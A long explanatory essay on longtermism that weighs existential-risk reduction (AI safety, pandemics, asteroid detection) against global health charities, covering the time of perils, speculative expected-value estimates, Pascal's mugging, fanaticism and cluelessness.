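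A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought Thorstad overstated how hard the required fall in risk would be to achieve. The commenter argued that engineers regularly reduce failure rates by similar factors when they build aircraft or satellites, and that civilisation ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane, particularly when people are trying to protect it. The comparison is imperfect because engineers learn from crashes, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

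Settling other planets, which some people expect to make humanity safer, would probably help mainly against natural disasters, and these are a small part of the risk. A single asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to destroy settlements on two planets. But Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, against one in six overall, so eliminating natural risks would remove less than a thousandth of the total. An engineered disease could travel to Mars on the next ship, and a few colonists would probably not stop a hostile AI clever enough to take over the Earth. Settlements light years apart would have more warning, but they are probably millennia away, and at 20% risk per century humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving another 5,000 years. Some have also argued that settling space would increase the risk by creating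 new military conflicts.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for instance if a single system takes control of the world and manages every other risk. Unlike settling other stars, this would happen soon enough to matter. But it could also make bad values permanent, so it might lengthen the future while making it worse.

Even a 0.01% risk of extinction per century is too high for the largest estimates to hold. The same commenter noted that this risk would leave humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. Reaching the centre of the Virgo Supercluster would take at least 50 million years, or 500,000 centuries, and the chance of surviving that long would be about 2 × 10⁻²². If one catastrophe could still destroy the whole civilisation, the expected number of biological inhabitants in the supercluster would fall from 10²³ to about 20. At a risk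 of one in a million per century, the chance of surviving the journey would be 61%. Bostrom's estimate therefore holds only if risk falls to around that level, or if settlements are so independent that no single disaster could reach them all.

### Later risks, other risks and falling birth rates

Thorstad's second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), criticises particular estimates, including one of Bostrom's. Bostrom calculated that if the future holds 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk over the next billion years as a single quantity. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Pessimists put the risk this century about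 100,000 times higher.

We can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next, but most of the cumulative risk falls in later centuries. Each later generation would have to keep the danger extremely low for the sake of descendants it will never meet, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless. Bostrom's multiplication is still correct for a reduction in this century's risk if later centuries will be safe, so the objection mainly shows that his calculation depends on that assumption.

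A similar problem arises when a project deals with only one danger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years unless a biological catastrophe killed them. Thorstad adds the other risks. If r is the total risk per century and b is the biological part, a 1% cut in b in every century gains approximately

10¹² × 0.01b/r² years of life,

where 10¹² is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century. If the cut lasts only for this century, the gain is 10¹² × 0.01b/r. The table gives the cost per year of life on the two methods that Greaves and MacAskill used.

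| Method | Original estimate | 20% total risk, permanent cut | 20% total risk, cut this century only | 1% total risk, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Third | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The best global health charities can add a year of life for about $100. On both methods, pandemic spending is less cost-effective than these charities if the calculation includes the other risks and assumes that the reduction in risk lasts for one century, even if the total risk is only 1%. These figures are based on the very broad and expensive programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered, so a cheaper, better-targeted project might still compare well with the charities.

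Thorstad's remaining correction concerns how many people will choose to have children. Estimates of future lives often assume that people will fill the available space, but the global fertility rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the rate settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. AI safety does no better than bednets at 25 billion future lives, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

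Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden conclude that preventing extinction isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models (*Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). According to Thorstad, they find that a large war or famine could reduce the number of future people by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would. If so, preventing such disasters would deserve much more attention from people who care about the far future.

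Projections of birth rates are better evidence than guesses about how many people a planet could hold, but they become much less reliable over many centuries because nobody knows what people will want or what technology will allow. Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will reverse the decline, since their birth rates are falling too, but he invites readers to remain uncertain. If there is a 1% chance that humanity instead stays at ten billion people for a million years, the expected number of future lives is a trillion. Digital minds might also multiply in ways that have little to do with human families.

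### When later events cancel the effect

A project can succeed and still make no difference to the distant future. A new constitution may improve a country for 200 years until a revolution replaces it and ends its effect, even though humanity survives. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), Christian Tarsney asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our influence on it fades.

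He gives several reasons to expect our influence to fade quickly. Forecasters do worse as they look further ahead, and hardly anyone has tested forecasts over more than a century. Small differences in a complex society may lead to very different outcomes. Few people in history have managed to predict what effects their choices would have even a few hundred years later.

Tarsney compares two uses of $1 million. One is certain to provide 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year in good health. The other funds a project that raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by p. Each year afterwards, there is a chance r that some event makes the project's earlier success irrelevant. In the simplest case, humanity goes extinct anyway. A flourishing civilisation could also arise in the world where the project had failed.

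In Thorstad's slightly simplified version, the expected value of the second project is

p ∫ (vₑ + vₛ n(st)) e⁻ʳᵗ dt,

where t is the number of years since settlement began and the integral runs until the universe becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at 10¹⁴ years. The Earth provides vₑ, or 6 billion QALYs a year, and each settled star provides vₛ, or 300 million. Ships travel outwards at speed s, a tenth of the speed of light, and n(st) is the number of stars they have reached. The factor e⁻ʳᵗ is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled the project's effect.

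According to Thorstad, the second project does more good if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. At that rate, half of the effect disappears in about 5,000 years. But the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so the expected gain per year rises for about 22,000 years before it starts to fall.

The answer depends heavily on how fast people settle space. Thorstad thinks settlers would take about a thousand years to develop a planet before moving on to a star five light years away, which reduces their average speed to 0.5% of the speed of light. The risk then has to be below 0.145% per century. If humanity never leaves Earth, the same formula requires a risk of about one in a million per century.

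These thresholds imply that p is about 2 in 100 trillion. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI, $1 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 100 million, 500,000 times as much. Tarsney chose values that make longtermism harder to defend, so someone who thinks money can buy more safety than Tarsney assumes can accept higher thresholds.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong if we maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. On some plausible views about the future, the case depends heavily on those probabilities, and whether they should drive our choices is a separate question. He also assumes that we can assign precise probabilities and that only total wellbeing matters, so he doesn't answer people who reject either assumption.

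Thorstad thinks we can rarely influence the far future to a significant degree. A forum post, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, lists three reasons he gives: the effects of an action may fade quickly, good and bad long-run effects may cancel out in expectation, and we may not know which actions would have large effects. But he accepts that longtermism seems to have been right about the Spaceguard Survey, so for him the question is how common such opportunities are.

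### What a small chance of safety is worth

Defenders of longtermism can accept all of these formulas and still reject the conclusion that reducing risk has only modest value. They need some probability that humanity will become safe for a long time, and they don't have to think it likely. If c is the probability that risk falls to 0.01% after the next century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth

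160v × c + 0.1v × (1 − c).

If c is 10%, this comes to about 16v, so the value falls by a factor of ten instead of 1,600. Even if c is 1%, the cut is worth 17 times as much as it would be if the danger were certain to continue. Greaves and MacAskill reason the same way about the size of the future. A 1% chance that risk falls to one in a million per century is worth as much here as certainty that it falls to 0.01% per century.

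To resist this, a critic has to be very confident that lasting safety won't come soon. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt each route to safety, but they don't justify putting the probability that at least one succeeds below one in 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill add that society could fund research into better projects, or save money until one appears. These options would also have to fail for the future to be beyond our influence.

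The table applies the formulas to their three projects, assuming that ten billion people live in each century and nobody leaves the Earth. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100.

| Later risk | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Asteroids, lives per $100 | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00000001 | 0.000009 | 0.05 |
| 10% chance of a fall to 0.01% after next century | 8 × 10¹² | 0.000002 | 0.0015 | 8 |
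| Certain fall to 0.01% after next century | 8 × 10¹³ | 0.00002 | 0.015 | 80 |

AI safety beats bednets in every row, while the other two projects never do. On these figures, a foundation can choose where to spend its first $100 without deciding whether there is a time of perils, but it must decide that to work out how much to spend, because AI safety starts out only twice as good as bednets in the first row and over 3,000 times as good in the last. A pessimist who attributes half of the 20% risk to AI should multiply the AI figures by 100, since Greaves and MacAskill used a probability of only 0.1%.

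If their guess about what $1 billion can achieve is 100 times too high, AI safety is worse than bednets in the first row but about three times as good in the second. The choice would then depend on whether the foundation thinks lasting safety has any real chance. Pandemic spending would match bednets if the total in the last row were a little less than twice as large, which could happen with a modestly bigger population. For asteroid detection to match bednets, there would need to be ten billion people in every century for about a billion years.

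## How much weight speculative estimates and tiny probabilities deserve

People often confuse two objections to the far-future argument. The first is that nobody should trust an enormous figure built from guesses. The second is that a minute chance of an enormous good shouldn't decide what we do, even if we know the chance exactly. Better evidence would answer only the first. That objection applies to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety, which relies on a guess. The second applies to their better-supported estimate for asteroid detection, which relies on a minute change in the probability of extinction.

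### Estimates that look too good

Karnofsky raised the first objection in a 2014 post for GiveWell. He wrote that he saw "no obvious analytical flaw" in Bostrom's claim that the number of possible future lives outweighs everything else, and he gave it some weight. But the claim depends on specific predictions about the distant future, and he found little support for them beyond speculation. He concluded that the argument wasn't robust and that it would be irrational to let it play an overwhelming role in his decisions. He still thought that reducing catastrophic risks was a promising area for donors.

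The method behind this judgement comes from an earlier GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by, in effect, giving each beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. By that method, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97, and the older one (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66)/210 = 4.70.

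Karnofsky thought that donors should treat estimates of a charity's value in the same way. Before a donor sees any estimate, she has some idea of how much good donations usually do, which is her prior. Suppose her prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. She then receives an estimate e, whose error has standard deviation σ. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. By Bayes's rule, her adjusted estimate should be

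(m/s² + e/σ²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/σ²).

The prior and the estimate are each weighted by their precision, which is the inverse of the variance. Suppose the usual donation does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a project does 1,000 units, with a standard error of 1,000. The adjusted estimate is (1 + 0.001)/(1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001. The donor should regard the project as barely better than average, even though the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

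This correction is much larger than the ones people usually make. A donor who thought there was a 99% chance that the estimate was worthless might still value the project at 1% of 1,000, or 10 units, and think this cautious. If the prior mean is 0 and the error is as large as the estimate, X, the formula becomes X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 about 0.001. A more extravagant estimate should therefore influence her less, unless the evidence for it is also better.

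Karnofsky trusts a conclusion more when several unrelated lines of analysis support it, because independent errors partly cancel out. But in the example with the estimate of 1,000, the donor would need a million independent estimates before her adjusted figure reached about 500.

Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, for the same reason that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he pointed out that this concerns how to calculate expected value, and is no objection to maximising it once the calculation is right. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, however, argues that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less certain of the reasoning behind an action, even if they have already adjusted the probability for this. In theory that counts the same doubt twice, but some extra hesitation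 is sensible in practice because few people can say how large the adjustment should be.

In response to the 2014 post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that simply saving resources for later use is a robust way to help the future. Karnofsky answered that if money were to be spent more than a century from now, he would find it very hard to set conditions on it that he could trust to reflect his values.

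### What the prior assumes

The figure of 1.001 depends heavily on the normal distribution, which gives extreme values almost no probability. In the example, a true value of 1,000 is 999 standard deviations above the mean. If the error were only 10, making the estimate accurate to about 1%, the formula would give (1 + 10)/(1 + 0.01), or about 11. The formula would require a donor with excellent evidence that a project does 1,000 units of good to believe that it does about 11, and anyone in that position would conclude that her prior was wrong.

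A normal prior therefore rules out enormous benefits before the donor looks at any evidence, so it can't show that a particular estimate is mistaken. If humanity could last a billion years, and if money can noticeably lower the risk of extinction, then some donations do vastly more good than the usual one. To be nearly certain that none do, a donor must be nearly certain that the future will be short or that her money can't affect it. Her experience of ordinary charities can't persuade her of that, though Thorstad's arguments about later risks might.

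Ord rejected normal and log-normal priors for cases like this. He noted that even some health programmes save about as much money as they cost, so their value per dollar has no upper limit. Karnofsky thought the log-normal distribution was a more reasonable approximation than Ord did, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it.

With a log-normal prior, the logarithm of a donation's value follows a bell curve, so a project is as likely to be ten times better than usual as ten times worse. The table assumes that the typical donation does 1 unit of good and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Rare successes pull the average up, so the expected value of a donation is about 14 units before the donor sees any estimate.

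| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A factor of 10 | 119 |
| 1,000 | A factor of 1,000 | 22 |
| 1 trillion | A factor of 10 | 3.8 million |
| 1 trillion | A factor of 1 million | 28 |

On this prior, good evidence can show that a project is extraordinarily valuable, but a wild guess of a trillion only doubles the donor's starting figure. So Karnofsky's conclusion holds for the least reliable estimates even without a normal prior.

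The largest possible payoffs can dominate a donor's decision before she has any evidence if their probability falls more slowly than their value rises. Suppose the probability that a donation does at least X units of good is 1/Xᵃ. If a is 1.5, the chance of doing at least a trillion units is 10⁻¹⁸, and a trillion multiplied by that chance is only a millionth of a unit. If a is 0.5, the chance is one in a million and the product is a million units, so the largest possibilities dominate.

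Nobody has data that would settle the value of a, but a donor can still ask how likely she would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. If a is 1.5, evidence that is a billion times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false would raise the expected gain from a trillion-unit claim to about 1,000 units. Astronomers' counts of asteroids are strong evidence of that general kind about how often impacts occur, but a guess about what $1 billion would do for AI safety is not, because people might easily make that guess even if it were wrong.

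### A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point

The calculation can lead to strange choices even when the probabilities are perfectly reliable. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom suggested that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵⁴ years of life for digital minds, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. Giving this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, he calculated that lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

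A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰. One per cent of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰, so the reduction is worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10²⁰, so he understated his own result by a factor of ten billion.

It is worrying that the slip makes no difference to his conclusion. On these figures, any project that lowered the risk by at least 10⁻⁴⁷ would be better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody understands the risks well enough to say whether a charity lowers them by 10⁻¹⁷ or by an amount with dozens more zeros. Scott Alexander, who quotes him in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), agrees that such arguments are very shaky. But he says that people concerned about AI risk generally think so too, and that their case doesn't depend on these arguments.

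### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns it into a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, in return for a larger sum the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly refuses, because a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100.

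The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair exchange. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet, giving up one happy day for an expected 100.

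Pascal could have escaped the mugger's argument if his confidence had kept falling as the promises grew, as it did when the mugger was offering money. Under Karnofsky's formula, it falls fast enough. But Pascal has already said that his one-in-10-quadrillion figure applies to any promise, however extravagant. To withdraw it, he needs a reason other than disliking the result to think the mugger is less likely to keep the larger promise.

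In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with a threat of extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger adds that the brewery supplying the pub also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish the vaccine that would save humanity. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, the brewery story a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Buying the stranger a pint therefore has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving humanity. Since ten quadrillion people could live on the Earth over the next billion years, the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

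Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life. The stranger describes this as 200 days, but a tenth of his own figure of 20,000 days is 2,000.

The stranger then points out that every action has some chance of causing or preventing extinction. Driving to one shop instead of another might mean colliding with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, but the stranger answers that the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide the matter. Someone who accepts this has to choose between shops by their effect on the risk of extinction, and may have no idea which shop lowers it.

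### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that no theory of choice can avoid all these problems without serious drawbacks. In their example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for another year of happy life. She can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten times as much life but has 99.9% of the first ticket's chance of working, and she can repeat the exchange as often as she likes.

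Each exchange looks like an excellent bargain. After 1,000 of them, though, her chance of getting anything is 37%. After 10,000 it is about one in 22,000, and after 50,000 it is about one in 5 × 10²¹. Every theory has to say one of three things about her:

- She should make every exchange, giving up a certain year of life for almost no chance of anything. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories reckless.
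- At some point she may refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. These theories are timid.
- Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. These theories give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the paradox as a reason to put the theory aside. He writes that formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can sometimes decline to use it without being irrational. That may well be right about the deathbed case, but it is less help to a foundation, which still has to decide whether the tool breaks for a given proposal about the far future, and what to use instead.

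*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts something close to the reckless option. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good, however tiny, is better than a modest good that is certain, provided the first good is large enough. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper describes a donor with £1,500. She can buy mosquito nets that will very likely save a life, or help a project to create computer-based minds that could live indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible. A fanatic gives it the money if its expected value is high enough.

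Wilkinson argues only that the alternatives to this result are worse, not that it is attractive. If the donor always prefers saving the one life to a tiny chance of the larger good, however large that good is, her preference must switch at some point as the probability of the larger good falls in small steps from certainty to almost zero. Somewhere along the way there must be two probabilities so close that she could hardly tell them apart, yet no increase in the size of the good makes up for the difference. A minuscule good at one probability could then be better than an astronomical good at a slightly lower one, as the Global Priorities Institute explains in another summary.

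Wilkinson's other main argument is that someone who cares about the total value in the world and rejects fanaticism may have to base her choices on remote events that she cannot affect. Whether she should buy mosquito nets today could depend on how much good existed in ancient Egypt. Worse, she may have to refuse the gamble while ignorant of those events, even if she knows she would prefer it whatever she learned about them. His *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument from Egypt against objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

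### The price of avoiding fanaticism

For someone who still can't accept fanaticism, the simplest alternative is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends. But how small the probabilities are depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. If a poisoned meal will kill one of ten million diners at random, each diner has a one in ten million chance of dying. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million, and considers each possible death separately, would ignore all of them, although somebody is certain to die. Petra Kosonen has also argued that ignoring small probabilities exposes a person to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to her but together leave her worse off for certain.

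The rule may not exclude the arguments that people want it to exclude. Suppose a grant raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.0000001%. Neither probability is small, so the whole difference still counts under a rule that ignores improbable outcomes. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ still counts for the same reason, as long as his 1% chance of a vast future is above the threshold. A stricter rule would ignore any tiny chance that one's own action makes a difference. That would block Bostrom's argument, but most voters would also have to ignore the effect of their votes.

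Another option is to cap how much any outcome can count. Let V be the total value in the world, measured in good lives, and suppose that its utility is V/(V + K), where K is a trillion. Utility then approaches 1 as V grows but never reaches it, so a mugger can't raise the utility of his offer without limit. But someone who maximises this utility is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, since she would take a certain 10¹⁵ lives over a 99.8% chance of 10³⁰.

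She also faces Wilkinson's problem about Egypt. Let B be the number of good lives that exist whatever she does. Saving 1,000 lives for certain adds about 1,000K/(B + K)² to utility, and a probability p of an almost unlimited number of lives adds about pK/(B + K). The gamble is therefore better when

p(B + K) > 1,000.

If p is one in ten billion, this requires B + K to exceed ten trillion. A donor who counts only the roughly 100 billion humans born so far should save the 1,000 lives. But she should take the gamble if past animals and distant aliens have together lived more than nine trillion equally good lives.

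Tarsney has proposed a different limit. On his view, we are rationally required to choose one option over another only when the first stochastically dominates the second, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Considered alone, neither a sure 1,000 lives nor a small chance of a trillion dominates the other. But we are very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, and adding that uncertainty to both options can make the gamble dominant.

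As a rough illustration, suppose that our uncertainty about the rest of the world has a spread of *W* lives, with probabilities that fall off exponentially on either side. A chance *p* of a prize much larger than *W* then dominates a sure gain of *a* lives when *p* is above about *a*/*W*. If *W* is a trillion and the sure gain is 1,000 lives, the threshold is one in a billion. Above it we have to take the gamble, and below it we may choose either. This keeps ordinary expected-value reasoning for most decisions and lets us refuse Pascal's mugger. But the threshold depends on *W*, so our uncertainty about remote events affects which choices are permitted.

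According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of another of his papers, Tarsney also argues against requiring people to reject tiny chances of vast goods. He describes two modified theories for those who insist on this requirement, but he thinks sceptics should prefer permissivism, the view that either choice is rational in some of these cases. A foundation could then fund either vaccines or a long shot without making a mistake. The drawback is that permissivism can't be used to settle the very cases people disagree about.

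### Whether safety work depends on tiny probabilities

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for working on existential risk is not fundamentally different from the case for voting, which nobody regards as a mugging. People also wear seat belts without worrying that they are fanatics, though a belt is very unlikely to save them on any given drive. If a short drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing the driver, and a belt halves that risk, wearing it has a one-in-20-million chance of saving her life.

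Greaves and MacAskill's estimates allow a comparison with spending on safety. The table shows how much $100 and the whole programme would each lower the probability of extinction.

| Programme | Effect of $100 | Effect of the whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection, $1.2 billion | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 300 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness, $250 billion | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 2.2 million |
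| AI safety, $1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

A donor who gives $100 to AI safety has a far smaller chance of making a difference than a driver who puts on a seat belt. She would have to give $5 million to match the driver's chance. But if ten million people each give $100, they fund the entire programme and together lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If it makes sense for a government to spend $1 billion on that, it is hard to see why it wouldn't make sense for ten million people to spend the same amount. If they all followed a rule of ignoring their own tiny contributions, they would all be worse off by their own standards.

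On the same estimate, spending a ten-thousandth of a cent on AI safety would reduce existential risk by 10⁻²⁰, the reduction in Bostrom's example. His example is therefore a poor guide to real decisions about AI, which involve larger sums and larger probabilities. He needs such small probabilities only to defend projects billions of times less effective than AI safety.

Pooling contributions doesn't improve the odds of every long shot. If computers can't support minds, no amount of money will make the second charity in Wilkinson's example succeed, and buying the stranger in the pub a thousand pints is no more likely to save humanity than buying him one. For a small contribution, we should ask how much the whole effort could achieve if others joined in.

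Voting and wearing a seat belt also differ from AI safety work in two ways. We can estimate the relevant probabilities fairly well from past elections and accident records, while the figure for AI is mostly judgement. And fastening a seat belt takes only a second, so a driver can justify it without assuming that 10²⁴ lives are at stake. The comparison shows that one person's small chance of making a difference is no reason to dismiss a project, but it doesn't show that the estimate of that chance is reliable.

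Asteroid detection has the opposite problem. Even if the whole world paid for it, it would lower the probability of extinction by only one in 300 billion, because the risk was already so small. Its far-future value comes almost entirely from multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of lives, so a funder who rejects fanaticism should give that value little weight. A funder who distrusts rough estimates should correct the figure for AI the most, and she can improve that figure by looking for better evidence that safety research works.

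## Whether the direction of long-run effects can be known

The estimates so far assume that money spent on safety makes humanity safer. If it makes extinction more likely instead, the same number of future lives multiplies the harm. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 spent on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion, which is worth a trillion expected lives. Suppose a donor thinks the money might instead raise the probability by the same amount. If she gives the helpful effect a 51% chance and the harmful one 49%, she should expect to save 20 billion lives, but reversing those percentages turns the expected gain into a loss of 20 billion. Nobody can judge such chances to within two percentage points, and a larger future increases both figures without making it any clearer which is right.

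### Effects that nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman thought that we are this ignorant about almost everything we do. His paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) attacks consequentialism, the family of views, including utilitarianism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* give his reasoning in steps. Acts that affect who comes into existence plausibly have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and many trivial acts help to bring such acts about. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

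*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who said that when they were both boys he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning. Much smaller acts can matter in the same way. *Cluelessness* (Greaves) describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child a couple conceives. The consequences of stopping then include that child's whole life and the lives of all its descendants.

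These effects don't fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. Greaves argues that random good and bad effects also rarely cancel completely. If 10,000 independent effects are each worth plus or minus one unit, their total is typically about 80 units from zero, and for a million effects, about 800. We can therefore never be much more than 50% confident that an act will turn out better than the alternative.

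Greaves thinks we can still compare acts by their expected value. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her leads to one. If we give the two stories equal probabilities, they cancel out, and only the foreseeable effects remain. She calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and regards it as harmless.

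Greaves's answer relies on a principle of indifference, under which we assign equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The probability that the book is red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple cases and harder ones.

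A forum reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, argues that consequences can matter even if we can't track them, so our ignorance isn't evidence against consequentialism. That may be a sound defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a funder decide what to do.

### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves thinks the real difficulty arises when we have specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects than another, other specific reasons to expect it to have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the reasons on the two sides are not symmetrical.

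Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children from malaria may increase the population, but parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. Mogensen cites studies in which the fall in births offsets the lives saved and others in which it doesn't. Even if we knew the effect on population, we would still have to decide whether it was good. More people put more strain on the environment, but larger populations have also tended to produce more inventions. Foreign funding for health services might also make governments less willing to provide them.

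These effects could outweigh the child's life even if they were tiny. If a future of 10⁵² lives has a 1% chance, as in Bostrom's calculation, 10⁵⁰ expected lives are at stake. Saving one child would then be a net loss if it raised the probability of extinction by more than one in 10⁵⁰. Nobody can estimate the effect of bednets on extinction anywhere near that precisely. Mogensen concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good may have no reason to prefer the bednet charity to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a critically ill child a special experience.

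### When a range of probabilities settles nothing

An ordinary expected-value comparison of these charities assigns a single probability to each outcome. Greaves and Mogensen consider whether, with evidence this poor, a reasonable person should have a range of probabilities instead.

The following example is adapted from Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. A donation to the bednet charity is worth 10 units to the child it saves, and a donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 unit to the child who gets the wish. If the world later runs out of resources, people in the future lose 100 units. Otherwise they gain 50. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, which has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If she funds bednets, her evidence says only that the chance, p, is between 10% and 80%. The expected value of bednets is then

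10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p.

| Chance of running out if she funds bednets | Value of bednets | Value of the wish | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 6 | Bednets |
| 30% | 15 | 6 | Bednets |
| 50% | −15 | 6 | The wish |
| 80% | −60 | 6 | The wish |

Bednets are better if p is below 36%, but she can't tell from her evidence whether it is. The two options aren't equally good either, because then adding one unit to the value of the wish would make it the better choice, and here it wouldn't. A bigger future makes the choice more important but also much harder to get right. If the stakes for future people were a thousand times larger, bednets would be better only if they raised the chance of running out by less than 0.006 percentage points, compared with six percentage points before.

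Mogensen uses the maximality rule, which says that one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. If neither option passes this test, either is permissible. A well-known flaw is that the rule lets a person turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet has the reverse payoffs. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule permits refusing each bet when it is offered. A more cautious rule ranks options by the lowest expected value in their range. In the charity example, this rule would require the donor to fund the wish, which is hard to believe.

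Mogensen claims only that we can't rule out the maximality rule. He is inclined to think that effective altruists' usual priorities are correct, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty. Greaves is also tentative. She points out that people face conflicting reasons when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and most make a sensible judgement and act on it.

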